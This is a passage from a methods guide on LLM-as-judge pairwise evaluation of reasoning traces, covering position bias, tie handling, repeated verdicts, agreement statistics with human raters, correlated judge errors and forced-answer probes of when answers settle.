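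The judge should come from a different family from the models being compared, and should not have supplied solutions, verdicts or rewards to either of them. The OGLS-SD comparison avoids the obvious links, because GPT-5.5 judged Qwen3 models that learned from a copy of themselves. When no judge is clearly independent, a team can use several from different families and check whether the result depends on which judge is used. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats the judge's family as an experimental factor in this way. It also stresses adjusting for quality, because a judge may favour its own family's outputs because they are better.

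### A checklist for building pairs

1. Choose problems that each model solves some of the time and that neither saw in training. Add problems before adding rollouts.
2. Sample the same number of rollouts from both models, with the same prompt, sampling settings and length limit. Record any difference in the limits used in training.
3. Pair the rollouts one-to-one at random and save the random seed.
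4. Put pairs with a truncated trace in their own group, and report the truncation rate for each method.
5. Sort the remaining pairs into both right, both wrong, only the new method right, and only the old method right. Judge all four groups and use the two matched groups to test whether correctness explains the result.
6. Record both lengths for every pair. Report the raw win rate and a length-adjusted one, with a separate slope for each matched group.
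7. Remove names, dates and special markers with the same script for both methods, and leave the wording alone.
8. Pick a judge that can solve the problems and had no part in training either model. Leave out the reference answer, or verify it first if the judge needs one.
9. Before the full run, try the judge on edited pairs in which the trace with more checking is sometimes the shorter one.

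## Running the judge: presentation order, ties and repeated verdicts

Position bias is the influence of presentation order on the judge's verdict. It matters most when the traces give the judge little other basis for a verdict. Here are two invented traces for the question "What is 15% of 80?"

> Trace A: 10% of 80 is 8 and 5% is 4, so the answer is 12.

> Trace B: 0.15 × 80 = 12.

When neither of two traces contains any checking, a judge that has to say which shows more self-reflection may pick the second one only because it read that one last. It would then pick the other trace if the order were swapped. A team that always puts the new method's trace second would count each of these answers as a win for the new method.

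### Random order, order swap and adjustment

Choosing at random which trace goes first needs no extra calls, and over many pairs neither method gains from its position. Some individual verdicts still depend on the order, though, and nobody can tell which ones. These verdicts also pull the win rate towards 50%. If the new method would win 70% of comparisons on merit but position alone decides half of the verdicts, it will score only 60%. Chance can also put one method in the favoured position more often than the other, so it is better to put each method first in exactly half of the pairs.

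An order swap doubles the number of calls because the judge sees every pair in both orders. But it balances order within each pair and shows the team which verdicts depended on it. Exchanging two traces can't change which one backtracks more, so a verdict that flips must be wrong in at least one order. The team can't tell which from the swap alone, so some pairs have no clear winner. The swap also can't reveal a verdict that is wrong in both orders.

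Statistical adjustment estimates how much presentation order affects the win rate and subtracts that effect. It needs no extra judge calls, as long as both methods have appeared in both positions. It corrects only the overall win rate, not individual verdicts, and it depends on an assumption about how the order effect works.

### The order effect in the 600-pair study

Li and colleagues showed each pair of traces in only one order, chosen at random. Their judge named a winner in 247 pairs and chose the trace shown second in 151 of them (61%). The counts below follow from the published win rates.

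| New method's trace | Decided pairs | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown first | 115 | 52 | 45.2% |
| Shown second | 132 | 88 | 66.7% |
| Both | 247 | 140 | 56.7% |

If the new method had always been shown first, the old method would have appeared to reason better. Li and colleagues report the mean of the two rates, 55.9%. The raw rate is slightly higher, at 56.7%, because the new method happened to be shown second more often.

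A logistic model does the same job more formally. Let *d* be the new method's advantage and *b* the advantage of the second slot, both measured in log-odds:

- log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *d* − *b* when the new method's trace is first, and
- log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *d* + *b* when it is second.

The observed log-odds are log(52/63) = −0.19 and log(88/44) = 0.69. Half their sum gives *d* ≈ 0.25, and half their difference gives *b* ≈ 0.44, so the slot had a larger effect than the training method. Setting *b* to zero gives an order-free win rate of 1 / (1 + e^−0.25), or about 56.2%.

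The two corrections nearly agree here because the bias is moderate. If *d* were 1 and *b* were 2, the mean of the two rates would be 61% and the model would give 73%, because the bias pulls the mean towards 50%. The model corrects for this pull only if the slot has the same effect in every pair. These figures can't test that assumption, because a model with two parameters always fits two rates exactly. Fitting the correctness groups separately gives a *b* of 0.60 when both answers are right and 0.22 when both are wrong, though groups this small could differ that much by chance.

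This model leaves out ties. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, use a standard extension that includes them. It puts the chances of "A", "B" and "tie" in the proportions

*v*_A e^δ : *v*_B : ν √(*v*_A *v*_B e^δ),

where *v*_A and *v*_B are the strengths of the methods in each slot, δ is the advantage of slot A, and ν is the judge's readiness to declare a tie.

A judge's verdicts can be unreliable even when the order term is near zero, because verdicts that flip in opposite directions when the order is swapped cancel in the estimate. In their data, GPT-5.4 showed no clear lean towards either slot when asked for its overall preference, yet swapping the order changed 13% of its verdicts in one condition and 23% in the other.

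### Eight votes in one order

Li and colleagues had the judge assess each pair eight times at temperature 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are) and accepted a verdict if at least five of the eight agreed. This reduces random noise but not position bias, which it can even amplify, because all eight runs showed the pair in the same order.

Suppose two traces are equally good and the judge picks the second 60% of the time because of its position. The second trace then gets five or more votes with probability 59%, the first with probability 17%, and neither with probability 23%. Among the pairs that reach consensus, the second trace wins 77%. Voting amplifies a slight real preference in the same way, so a win rate from consensus verdicts can't be compared with one from single verdicts.

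The rule also leaves many pairs undecided. The judge could answer that A was better, B was better, both were good or both were bad. If four votes are "both good" and four are "both bad", the pair has no consensus even though all eight votes are ties.

The published counts don't add up. Li and colleagues list 140 wins for the new method, 107 for the old one, 81 ties between good traces and 13 between bad ones, for a total of 341. But they also report that 434 pairs reached consensus and 166 didn't, so 93 pairs are missing from the list. (The number of pairs in which both answers were right is also 341, apparently by coincidence.) The gap doesn't affect the win rates, which use only the 140 and the 107, but readers can't tell how many of the remaining pairs were ties and how many were undecided.

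Either way, the headline figure covers 247 of the 600 pairs. Giving each method half a point for the other 353 would put the new method at 52.8%. That is a fairer summary of how much the two models' traces differ, while the headline figure shows which method the judge favored when its verdict was firm.

### How often the order changes the verdict

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, all to about the same length. Four judges compared the summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. The verdict flipped between orders on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and prompt layout, compared with the 50% expected if a judge chose at random.

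Reasoning traces are often much longer than these summaries. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) swapped the presentation order in pairs of creative texts averaging 3,500 tokens and medical reviews averaging 4,800. On the creative texts, Kimi-K2.6 changed its verdict on 10.6% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini on 78.7%. GPT-5.2, though newer than GPT-4o-mini, still changed its verdict on 46% of the creative pairs and 56% of the medical ones.

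How often verdicts change with presentation order depends on the question as well as the judge. Ai and colleagues compared chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Eight judges answered six questions about each pair in a single call, with ties allowed. On average, 31.4% of verdicts changed with the order, and even the most consistent judge changed 24.4% of its verdicts. When the advertisement was labelled as sponsored, the average was 22% when judges were asked which advertisement was easier to notice and 42% when they were asked which they would be more likely to click. GPT-5.4 ranged from 13% on how naturally the text flowed to 52% on clicking. A team should therefore report a flip rate for each of its questions, because a judge that is consistent on backtracking may be less so on premature commitment.

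The favoured slot also varies with the prompt layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary was first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever was second on 1%. When the article came after the summaries, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. A correction estimated with one prompt is therefore unsafe to use with another, and moving the problem statement from the top of the prompt to the bottom could reverse the bias.

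### Close pairs

Order has the most influence when two texts are nearly equal on the question asked, as the logistic model predicts. With the *b* of 0.44 from the 600-pair study, two equal traces would each win 39% of the time from the first slot and 61% from the second. A trace with a log-odds advantage of 3 would win 93% of the time from the first slot and 97% from the second.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) found this pattern in judgements of school texts, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and student essays, which people had scored. The table shows results for three of their six judges. "Closest" means the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps between the human ratings, and "furthest" means the quarter with the largest.

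| Judge and texts | Flips, closest pairs | Flips, furthest pairs | Flips that favoured the first text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, school texts | 34% | 4% | 97% |
| Ministral-3-14B, school texts | 27% | 3% | 89% |
| Gemma-3-12B, school texts | 43% | 4% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, essays | 38% | 16% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-14B, essays | 23% | 6% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, essays | 22% | 5% | 86% |

GPT-5.4-mini and Ministral-3-14B favoured the first text in one task and the second in the other, which is another reason not to reuse a position-bias correction from a different task.

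Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs do little harm when the aim is to rank many texts, because the pairs that are far apart determine most of the ranking. Across twelve combinations of judge and dataset, how well the judge reproduced the human ranking correlated at 0.90 with its consistency on the furthest pairs, but only at 0.25 with its consistency on the closest pairs. With only twelve points, the correlations are imprecise, but the difference between them is large.

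Their argument is less reassuring for a comparison of two training methods. Two versions of one model often write similar traces, so most pairs may be close and few will differ enough to settle the result. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more when the systems perform similarly.

The study of summaries seems to conflict with theirs. The pairs on which its judges flipped were barely more alike than the rest, with an average similarity of 0.876 against 0.868 on a measure of overlap in meaning. But all of its pairs were near-paraphrases, which leaves little room for a trend. Also, traces can be worded differently and still be close on the question asked. The two traces about 15% of 80 use different methods but tie on backtracking because neither withdraws anything.

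### Letting the judge answer "no difference"

Zarei and colleagues found that letting the judge call a tie doesn't reliably resolve close pairs by itself. When they added an "equal" option, the share of pairs with conflicting verdicts rose in six of eight combinations of judge and layout. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, it rose from 27% to 39%. Direct reversals became rarer, but on another 26% of pairs the judge said "equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. The new option added a second borderline, between "equal" and "slightly better", where the judge could be inconsistent.

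DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its conflicts rose from 53% to 70%. The new wording alone changed how it chose between the two summaries.

The "equal" option worked much better when the judge first wrote an analysis of each summary, which resembles the separate analyses recommended earlier for traces. In a version of the test with four separate criteria, the analyses and the "equal" option together reduced conflicts by 44% to 65% in all eight settings, but they also produced many ties. The same summary won in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons, compared with 37% to 73% with the analyses alone. Nobody had labelled the summaries by hand, so the number of correct ties is unknown.

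Even so, the judge should be able to answer "no difference", because a forced winner carries no information when neither trace backtracks. A team should plan for few clear winners, though. If traces behave like those summaries, 240 pairs could yield between 21 and 70 per question.

The prompt should also define a tie, for example as two traces whose quoted evidence shows the behaviour equally often and strongly. A general instruction to answer "Tie" when uncertain may not be enough. Ai and colleagues gave their judges this instruction, but GPT-5.4 answered "Tie" on fewer than 4% of the comparisons that people had called ties.

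### What to do with a flipped verdict

Suppose a judge compares 240 pairs in both orders. The new method wins both times in 84 pairs and the old method in 60. The verdict flips in 72 pairs, and the judge answers "no difference" both times in 24.

| Treatment of flipped pairs | New method | Old method | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as ties | 35.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Half a point each, with ties also split | 55.0% | 45.0% | – |
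| Exclude, along with ties | 58.3% | 41.7% | – |

The first two rows contain the same information, because giving each method half a point splits the tie between them. Averaging the win rates from the two orders gives the same result as half points. Exclusion measures how often the new method wins when the judge is consistent, and it discards the evidence that the methods are often hard to tell apart. In an extreme case with 10 consistent wins, 5 consistent losses and 225 flips, the new method's win rate would be 67% with exclusion and 51% with half points.

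Half points are the better choice for a headline figure, reported with the number of consistent wins, flips and agreed ties. These counts are needed because a flip and an agreed tie earn the same points, although a flip is a sign of an unreliable judge and an agreed tie may be a good answer.

If the judge picks a winner in one order and answers "no difference" in the other, the simplest rule is to average the two verdicts. With a win worth 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0, the trace it picked scores ¾. Averaging keeps a weak preference that a rule requiring the same verdict in both orders would discard.

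### Repeating the same call

A judge can also give different verdicts on an identical prompt. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. A single call matched the 50-call majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about three calls, and reaching 95% took eleven. On the less stable half of the pairs, 50 calls weren't always enough to reach 95%.

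The presentation order varied at random between calls, so these figures mix position bias with random noise. One judge also seemed to favour the first response, but GPT-4o-mini had written every "response A" and GPT-4o every "response B", so the judge may instead have preferred GPT-4o-mini's responses.

Zarei and colleagues isolated the random variation by sending identical prompts three times. Between any two passes, 2% to 4% of the winners changed for the two judges that don't reason before answering, and 11% to 15% for the two that do. But the overall flip rates moved by at most 5.7 percentage points, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

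Because a win rate is an average over many pairs, judging extra pairs usually improves its precision more than spending the same number of calls on repeated votes. Suppose the judge departs from its own majority verdict 14% of the time on every pair, and the methods are evenly matched. Judging 240 pairs eight times each and averaging the votes would then be about as precise as judging 415 pairs once each, but it would take 1,920 calls instead of 415. This assumes that the extra pairs come from new problems. When there are no new problems left, repeated votes still help a little, and half of them should use each order.

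### Judge settings

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a judge more repeatable. In Yagubyan's study, departures from the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some variation remains because of how providers run their models, and some reasoning models don't allow the setting. Low temperature has no effect on position bias, so a judge that always picks the second trace will continue to do so.

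Reasoning before the verdict doesn't always make a judge less sensitive to order. In the study of long texts, turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode raised its flip rate from 16% to 21% on creative writing and from 21% to 38% on medical reviews. Its average accuracy without rubrics or reference texts fell from 54.6% to 49.8%, though it rose slightly on creative writing. Results from one model don't overturn the more favourable result in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, but they are a good reason to try both modes in a pilot.

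How much the judge reasons can also change how often it declares a tie. When Zarei and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120b on the same pairs at low, medium and high reasoning effort, it answered "equal" 12.7%, 5.8% and 2.3% of the time. Two teams using the same judge at different effort settings could therefore report different tie rates.

Small changes to the prompt's wording can also affect the verdict. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, so the wording has to stay fixed once the main run begins.

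The log should contain the version identifier returned with each reply, the provider, the date, the temperature, the reasoning setting and the full prompt. A model's public name is not enough, because a provider can update the model behind it. Zarei and colleagues didn't save the exact versions that served their main run, so they can't check them now. By the time they repeated some of the calls, their provider had stopped offering DeepSeek-V3.1 as a standard service, and they had to use another deployment.

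### A run with 240 pairs

This procedure assumes thirty problems, eight rollouts from each method and one-to-one pairing. It uses the six questions from the section on balanced wording. Opposite wordings cancel a judge's tendency to pick the same slot every time, but they can't stop it from favoring whichever trace it read last, so each question still needs to be asked with the traces in both orders.

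1. Pilot each candidate judge on 20 pairs from other problems, in both orders. Among the judges that pass the edited-trace test, choose the one with the fewest flips.
2. Fix the prompt, the position of the problem statement and the judge's settings.
3. Have the judge analyse each of the 480 traces alone and list its evidence for each behaviour.
4. Ask each question in a fresh call, once in each order, with "no difference" allowed. Give the judge the two lists of evidence for that behaviour. Shuffle the calls, so that a change at the provider doesn't affect only one order.
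5. Retry a failed call once, then record it as missing. Never count a failure as a tie. Count failures separately for each method, because long traces are more likely to exceed the judge's input limit.
6. Average the scores from the two orders, and save every original answer.
7. Repeat the whole process, including the analyses, on 40 randomly chosen pairs. An order swap can't reveal a mistake in an analysis, because both orders use the same one.
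8. For each question, report the flip rate, the tie rate and the new method's win rate from each slot.

| Step | Calculation | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, one judge | 40 analyses + 20 pairs × 6 questions × 2 orders | 280 |
| Analyses | 480 traces | 480 |
| Comparisons | 240 pairs × 6 questions × 2 orders | 2,880 |
| Repeats | 80 analyses + 40 pairs × 6 questions × 2 orders | 560 |
| Total | | 4,200 |

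Most of these calls are short, because the judge compares lists of evidence instead of full traces. With traces of 8,192 tokens and comparison prompts of around 1,500, this cuts the input for the main run from about 47 million tokens to about 8 million.

A team that can't run all 2,880 comparisons can show each pair in one order, with each method first in exactly half of the pairs. This takes 1,440 comparisons, but the team then has to rely on the statistical adjustment and can't tell which verdicts would have changed in the other order. Asking all six questions in one call, in both orders, takes only 480 calls but brings back the risk of a halo effect. Collecting eight votes per question in a single order would take 11,520 calls and wouldn't remove the position bias.

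## Checking the judge against people, other judges and other measures

A judge's verdicts can be consistent but wrong. For example, if a judge treats every "wait" as a withdrawn step, it can pick the same trace when the call is repeated or the order of the traces is swapped, so neither test catches the mistake. Testing validity, meaning whether the verdicts are right, requires evidence from outside the judge. The most direct evidence is people's judgments of the same traces.

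In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) show that a judge can be consistent without being valid. They ran 21 judges on three public sets of answer pairs, collecting about 541,000 judgments, and measured how reliably sixteen of the judges repeated their verdicts at temperature 0. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1. But it picked the same slot about 69% of the time when it saw every pair in both orders, and it ranked third from last of the 21 on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs with an objectively correct choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as repeatable, at 0.988, and picked its favoured slot 62.5% of the time. A fixed preference for one slot makes a judge more repeatable, so repeatability alone is a poor reason to choose a judge.

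Validity on one kind of text also doesn't reliably carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on the human preferences in MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off the reasoning of judges that normally reason, so teams that leave it on may get a different ranking. Either way, a good score on a public benchmark is weak evidence that a judge can recognise backtracking, so teams have to test the judge on their own traces, with their own questions.

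### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. Raters who paid no attention would still agree sometimes, and they would agree often if one label was very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random.

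Suppose a person and a judge compare 100 pairs of traces for backtracking. The person answers "A" 30 times, "B" 30 times and "no difference" 40 times. The judge answers "A" 40 times, "B" 40 times and "no difference" 20 times. They agree on 66 pairs. They would agree by chance on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs, so κ = (0.66 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.50. Their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect. Values between about 0.4 and 0.6 are commonly called "moderate", and those between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial".

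On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Most of this gap probably comes from ties that the judges missed, though the paper attributes it to chance. With three roughly equally common labels, a judge that agreed with people 85% of the time would have a kappa of 0.78, so chance can explain only a small part of the gap. The paper reports a kappa of about 0.48, probably because its raw figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while its kappa apparently includes those pairs. A kappa of 0.48 would then mean about 65% agreement over all the pairs. Missed ties are a problem for comparisons of similar models, where ties are common.

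### The 100-pair human audit

Li and colleagues checked the judge from the 600-pair study against three graduate students in computer science. The students independently labeled 100 pairs of traces, drawn from the pool used for CPT's training data, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They used the same four labels as the judge, two of which are ties.

Fleiss' kappa extends the same idea to any number of raters, so it can measure agreement among all three students. Observed agreement is now the share of pairs of raters who match, averaged over the items. All three students agreed on 70 items, which each count as 1. On 25 items only two students agreed, so one of the three pairs matched and each item counts as ⅓. All three differed on the last 5 items, which count as 0. Observed agreement is therefore (70 + 25/3) / 100 = 78.3%. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of the four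 labels, about 25.2% here, so κ = (0.783 − 0.252) / (1 − 0.252) = 0.71.

Despite the small sample, the judge was clearly a worse rater than another student would have been. Two students gave the same label 78% of the time on average, while the judge matched a given student 64% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa with the three students was 0.55, 0.53 and 0.47. It matched their majority label on 62 of the 95 items that had one, or 65.3%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way.

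Many of the disagreements were about ties. The students called 53, 41 and 48 of the pairs ties, while the judge called 40. When both traces were right, the judge tended to pick the tidier one where a person saw no difference, and when both were wrong, it tended to pick the less wrong one. The instructions may explain some of this. Li and colleagues told the students to call two traces equally good if both reached the right answer without a clear logical flaw, but the judge's prompt had no such rule. For a fair comparison, people and the judge need the same definition of a tie.

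The audit probably overstates how well the judge performed in the 600-pair study. In 45 of the 100 audited pairs, only one trace had the right answer. The students and the judge could see the correct answer, and the students had instructions to prefer the trace that reached it, so these pairs were presumably the easy ones to judge. The 600-pair study used only matched pairs, the kind on which Li and colleagues describe the judge making mistakes.

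The students also judged overall quality, so the audit doesn't show whether the judge can recognise any particular behaviour. One error Li and colleagues list is choosing a winner because only one trace had a verification step. That verdict could well have been right if the question had been which trace shows more self-reflection.

### Agreement on separate behaviours

*BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) studied how models reason about questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, and validated its judge separately for each behaviour. Two people marked eight behaviours as present or absent in 100 traces, and the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, labelled the same traces. The table shows six of the eight behaviours.

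| Label | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Overthinking (repeated second-guessing) | 83% | 0.64 |
| Meta reflection (questioning the intent or framing of the question) | 84% | 0.64 |
| Bias acknowledgement (noticing that its own reasoning may rest on a stereotype) | 84% | 0.46 |
| Outside topical knowledge (using facts that the question didn't supply) | 64% | 0.30 |
| Missing logic | 49% | 0.18 |
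| Unresolved | 77% | 0.07 |

The last row is the best argument for reporting kappa. The raters agreed 77% of the time, but a kappa of 0.07 implies that they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. Chance agreement is this high when a behaviour is rare, because two raters who almost always answer "absent" will almost always agree. Ramineni and colleagues dropped the two labels with a kappa below 0.3 before analysing their results.

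Bias acknowledgement is the closest of these labels to self-reflection as defined earlier, since it requires questioning the trace's own assumptions, and the judge reached only moderate agreement on it. The figures may also be slightly inflated, because they cover the whole labelled set, including 21 traces that Ramineni and colleagues had used to choose the judge and its prompt.

Their pilot shows how much definitions can affect agreement between annotators. On a first set of 12 traces, the two annotators' kappa was 0.00 for meta reflection and 0.40 for overthinking. After they refined the definitions and examples, the values rose to 1.00 and 0.82. But they measured the improvement on the same traces, so some of it may come from having settled those cases. A team that rewrites a definition should test it on new traces.

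For backtracking, the best evidence comes from Roytburg and colleagues, who had two people count backtracks in 60 traces, 20 of which both people read. Agreement between the people and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a kappa of 0.71 on whether a trace backtracked at all, but only 0.23 on the exact number of backtracks. The counts still ranked the traces in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.86 in mathematics, 0.92 in science and 0.72 in logic puzzles.

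This is encouraging because pairwise comparison requires only the order. However, the traces came from twelve models, some of which backtrack far more than others, so agreement will probably be lower when a team compares two versions of one model.

### What a second judge adds

Checking the judge against another model is far cheaper than hiring annotators, and models tend to agree with each other about reasoning behaviours. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps of reasoning traces as reflection, backtracking or "others". Any two of them gave the same label to more than 85% of the steps, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o agreed on about 94%.

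These are raw agreement rates, so how to interpret them depends on how many steps were labelled "others". If 80% were, with 12% reflection and 8% backtracking, chance agreement would be 66%, and 85% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.56. If 90% were "others", with 6% reflection and 4% backtracking, the same 85% would mean a kappa of about 0.19. Without the label shares, readers can't tell whether the judges agreed on which steps were reflection or mostly on which steps were not.

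*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) reports kappa for three small judge models, each with seven to nine billion parameters. The judges labelled every sentence of a trace with one of six behaviours, including verification, self-correction and strategy shifting. Kappa was 0.72 for individual sentences, and the judges' rates of each behaviour per problem had an average rank correlation of 0.85. The judges disagreed mostly about whether to label a passage as a correction or a new strategy when the trace admits an error and changes course. Such passages also make backtracking hard to define, so a team can expect most disputes to be about them and should use one as its borderline example.

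A second judge can also show that a result depends on the choice of judge. Roytburg and colleagues first labelled backtracking with Gemini 2.5 Flash, then repeated the labels with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On mathematics traces, Gemini 3.1 Pro differed most from the other judges. Its kappa with the consensus of the other two was 0.44 on whether a trace backtracked at all, compared with 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also ranked the twelve models somewhat differently. But people had checked only the labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may be the least accurate of the three, or it may have avoided a mistake that the two older judges share.

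### Judges that share their mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often LLM judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

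A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding judges of the same kind can never bring the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Kohli also tested the judges on 1,000 pairs of answers with a known better one, which is closer to comparing traces. There the correlation was 0.44 and the nine judges were worth 1.99 votes. At that correlation, a panel of three is worth about 1.6.

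Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the sentence pairs, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Some of these "errors" may be on pairs that people also disagreed about, but that can't fully explain the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

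Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel with the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Using judges from several families still helps against self-preference.

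Kohli's judges weren't reading reasoning traces, so the exact numbers may differ for traces, but the same risk could apply. If three judges all count "let me double-check" as evidence of a check, they will agree and all be wrong. Disagreement within a panel is therefore more informative than agreement, because it shows which pairs a person should read. A team can calculate φ for its own panel, but it needs human labels to know which verdicts were errors.

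### Marker counts

A count of words like "wait" is a poor measure of self-reflection, as the shop problem showed, but it is a useful comparison because its mistakes are predictable. Suppose a judge named a consistent winner in 144 pairs, and the trace with more marker words per thousand tokens won in 108 of them. The judge and the count disagree on the other 36 pairs.

Those 36 pairs, where the judge and the word count disagree, are the most useful ones for people to read. If people side with the judge on 27 of them, it is picking up something that the word list misses. If they side with it on only 18, it is no better than the word list on these pairs, and the team could save money by using the word list instead. If the judge and the count had agreed on 140 of the 144 pairs, the team would have reason to suspect that the judge was responding to the words themselves, and to recheck its verdicts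 on the traces edited to add empty words.

Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that a keyword list, with entries such as "hold on" and "another approach", agreed with each of their three judges on more than 85% of steps. They take this as a sign that the labels are reliable, but it could also mean that the judges relied on the same keywords. Each judge saw a single step without the rest of the trace, so it could not tell whether "wait, let me verify" led to a check.

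### When the answer was settled

People, judges and word lists all work from the text. In a forced-answer probe, the researcher instead cuts a trace short, adds a phrase that makes the model answer at once, and records the answer. Doing this several times at each of many cut points shows roughly when the model's answer settled.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, used this probe to detect whether a model already had the answer before it wrote its reasoning. They gave a small Qwen model 50 school mathematics problems twice, once normally and once with a hint that stated the answer. They cut each trace every 30 tokens and made the model answer five times at each cut. They counted the answer as settled at the first cut where at least four of the five answers matched the model's final answer.

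The typical answer settled 73% of the way through the trace without the hint and 3% of the way through with it. Shen and colleagues summarise this separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen trace without the hint settles later than a randomly chosen trace with it. Their AUROC was 0.878, where 0.5 would be chance. It rose to 0.931 when they kept only the 40 problems that the model solved both with and without the hint, so the probe wasn't just detecting wrong answers.

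They had originally expected honest reasoning to include reversals, in which the forced answers moved away from the final answer before coming back to it. This measure performed close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.520. They call these reversals backtracking, but they didn't measure withdrawn steps in the text, so the result doesn't show that visible backtracking is uninformative. With only five answers per cut, the probe would also have missed small reversals.

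The 0.878 also needs some caution because Shen and colleagues left the hint in the prompt when they forced the answers, so the model could copy it. The experiment shows that the probe can detect an answer that was available from the start, but its ability to detect the subtler differences between two training methods is untested.

### Displayed doubt and actual doubt

The probe is still valuable because it shows something a judge can't detect. The table gives invented results for two traces that both include "Hmm, I'm not sure about this" halfway through, followed by a check on a small case. The probe forces five answers at each cut.

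| Share of the trace kept | Trace X: answers matching its final answer | Trace Y: answers matching its final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 40% | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 70% | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 100% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A judge that followed its instructions would correctly rate the text of X and Y as equal on self-reflection. But the doubt in X came after the answer had settled, while the doubt in Y came before. Because the judge measures what a trace displays, a team that wants to claim that a training method makes its model less sure of itself early on also needs evidence like that in the last two columns.

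An answer that settles early doesn't prove that the later checks weren't real. The check in X could have found an error and changed the answer, as checks sometimes do. Early settling isn't always premature either, as the example of 51 showed. The probe shows when the answer settled, but somebody still has to read the trace to find out what supported it.

A sensible way to check premature commitment is to use the probe to compare the two methods on the same problems. If the judge finds less premature commitment in the new method's traces, the probe should usually show that their answers settle later too. If the answers settle just as early, the new method may have changed how the model writes more than how it decides, and the team should read some of the traces before claiming otherwise.

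Noise in the probe also tends to make the first crossing of the threshold come too early. If the true chance of a match at some cut is 60%, four or more of five answers will match about 34% of the time. Over three such cuts, the probability that at least one passes the threshold is about 71%. The average share of non-matching answers over the whole trace is less sensitive to a chance result at one cut, and it worked slightly better for Shen and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.904.

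The cost depends mainly on the number of cuts. Cutting an 8,192-token trace every 30 tokens gives 273 cuts, which require 1,365 forced answers at five per cut. Twenty evenly spaced cuts require 100 answers per trace, or 10,000 for a sample of 100 traces. Each answer is a short call to one of the small models under study, so it is much cheaper than a call to a judge.

### A validation plan

For the run with 240 pairs, about 100 labelled pairs per behaviour is a reasonable target. If people and the judge agree on 75% of them and chance agreement is 35%, kappa is 0.62, with a margin of error of about 0.13. With 50 pairs, the margin is 0.18, which is narrow enough to identify a very poor judge but too wide to separate a mediocre one from a good one. With 200 pairs, the margin is 0.09. The real margins will be somewhat wider because some pairs come from the same problem.

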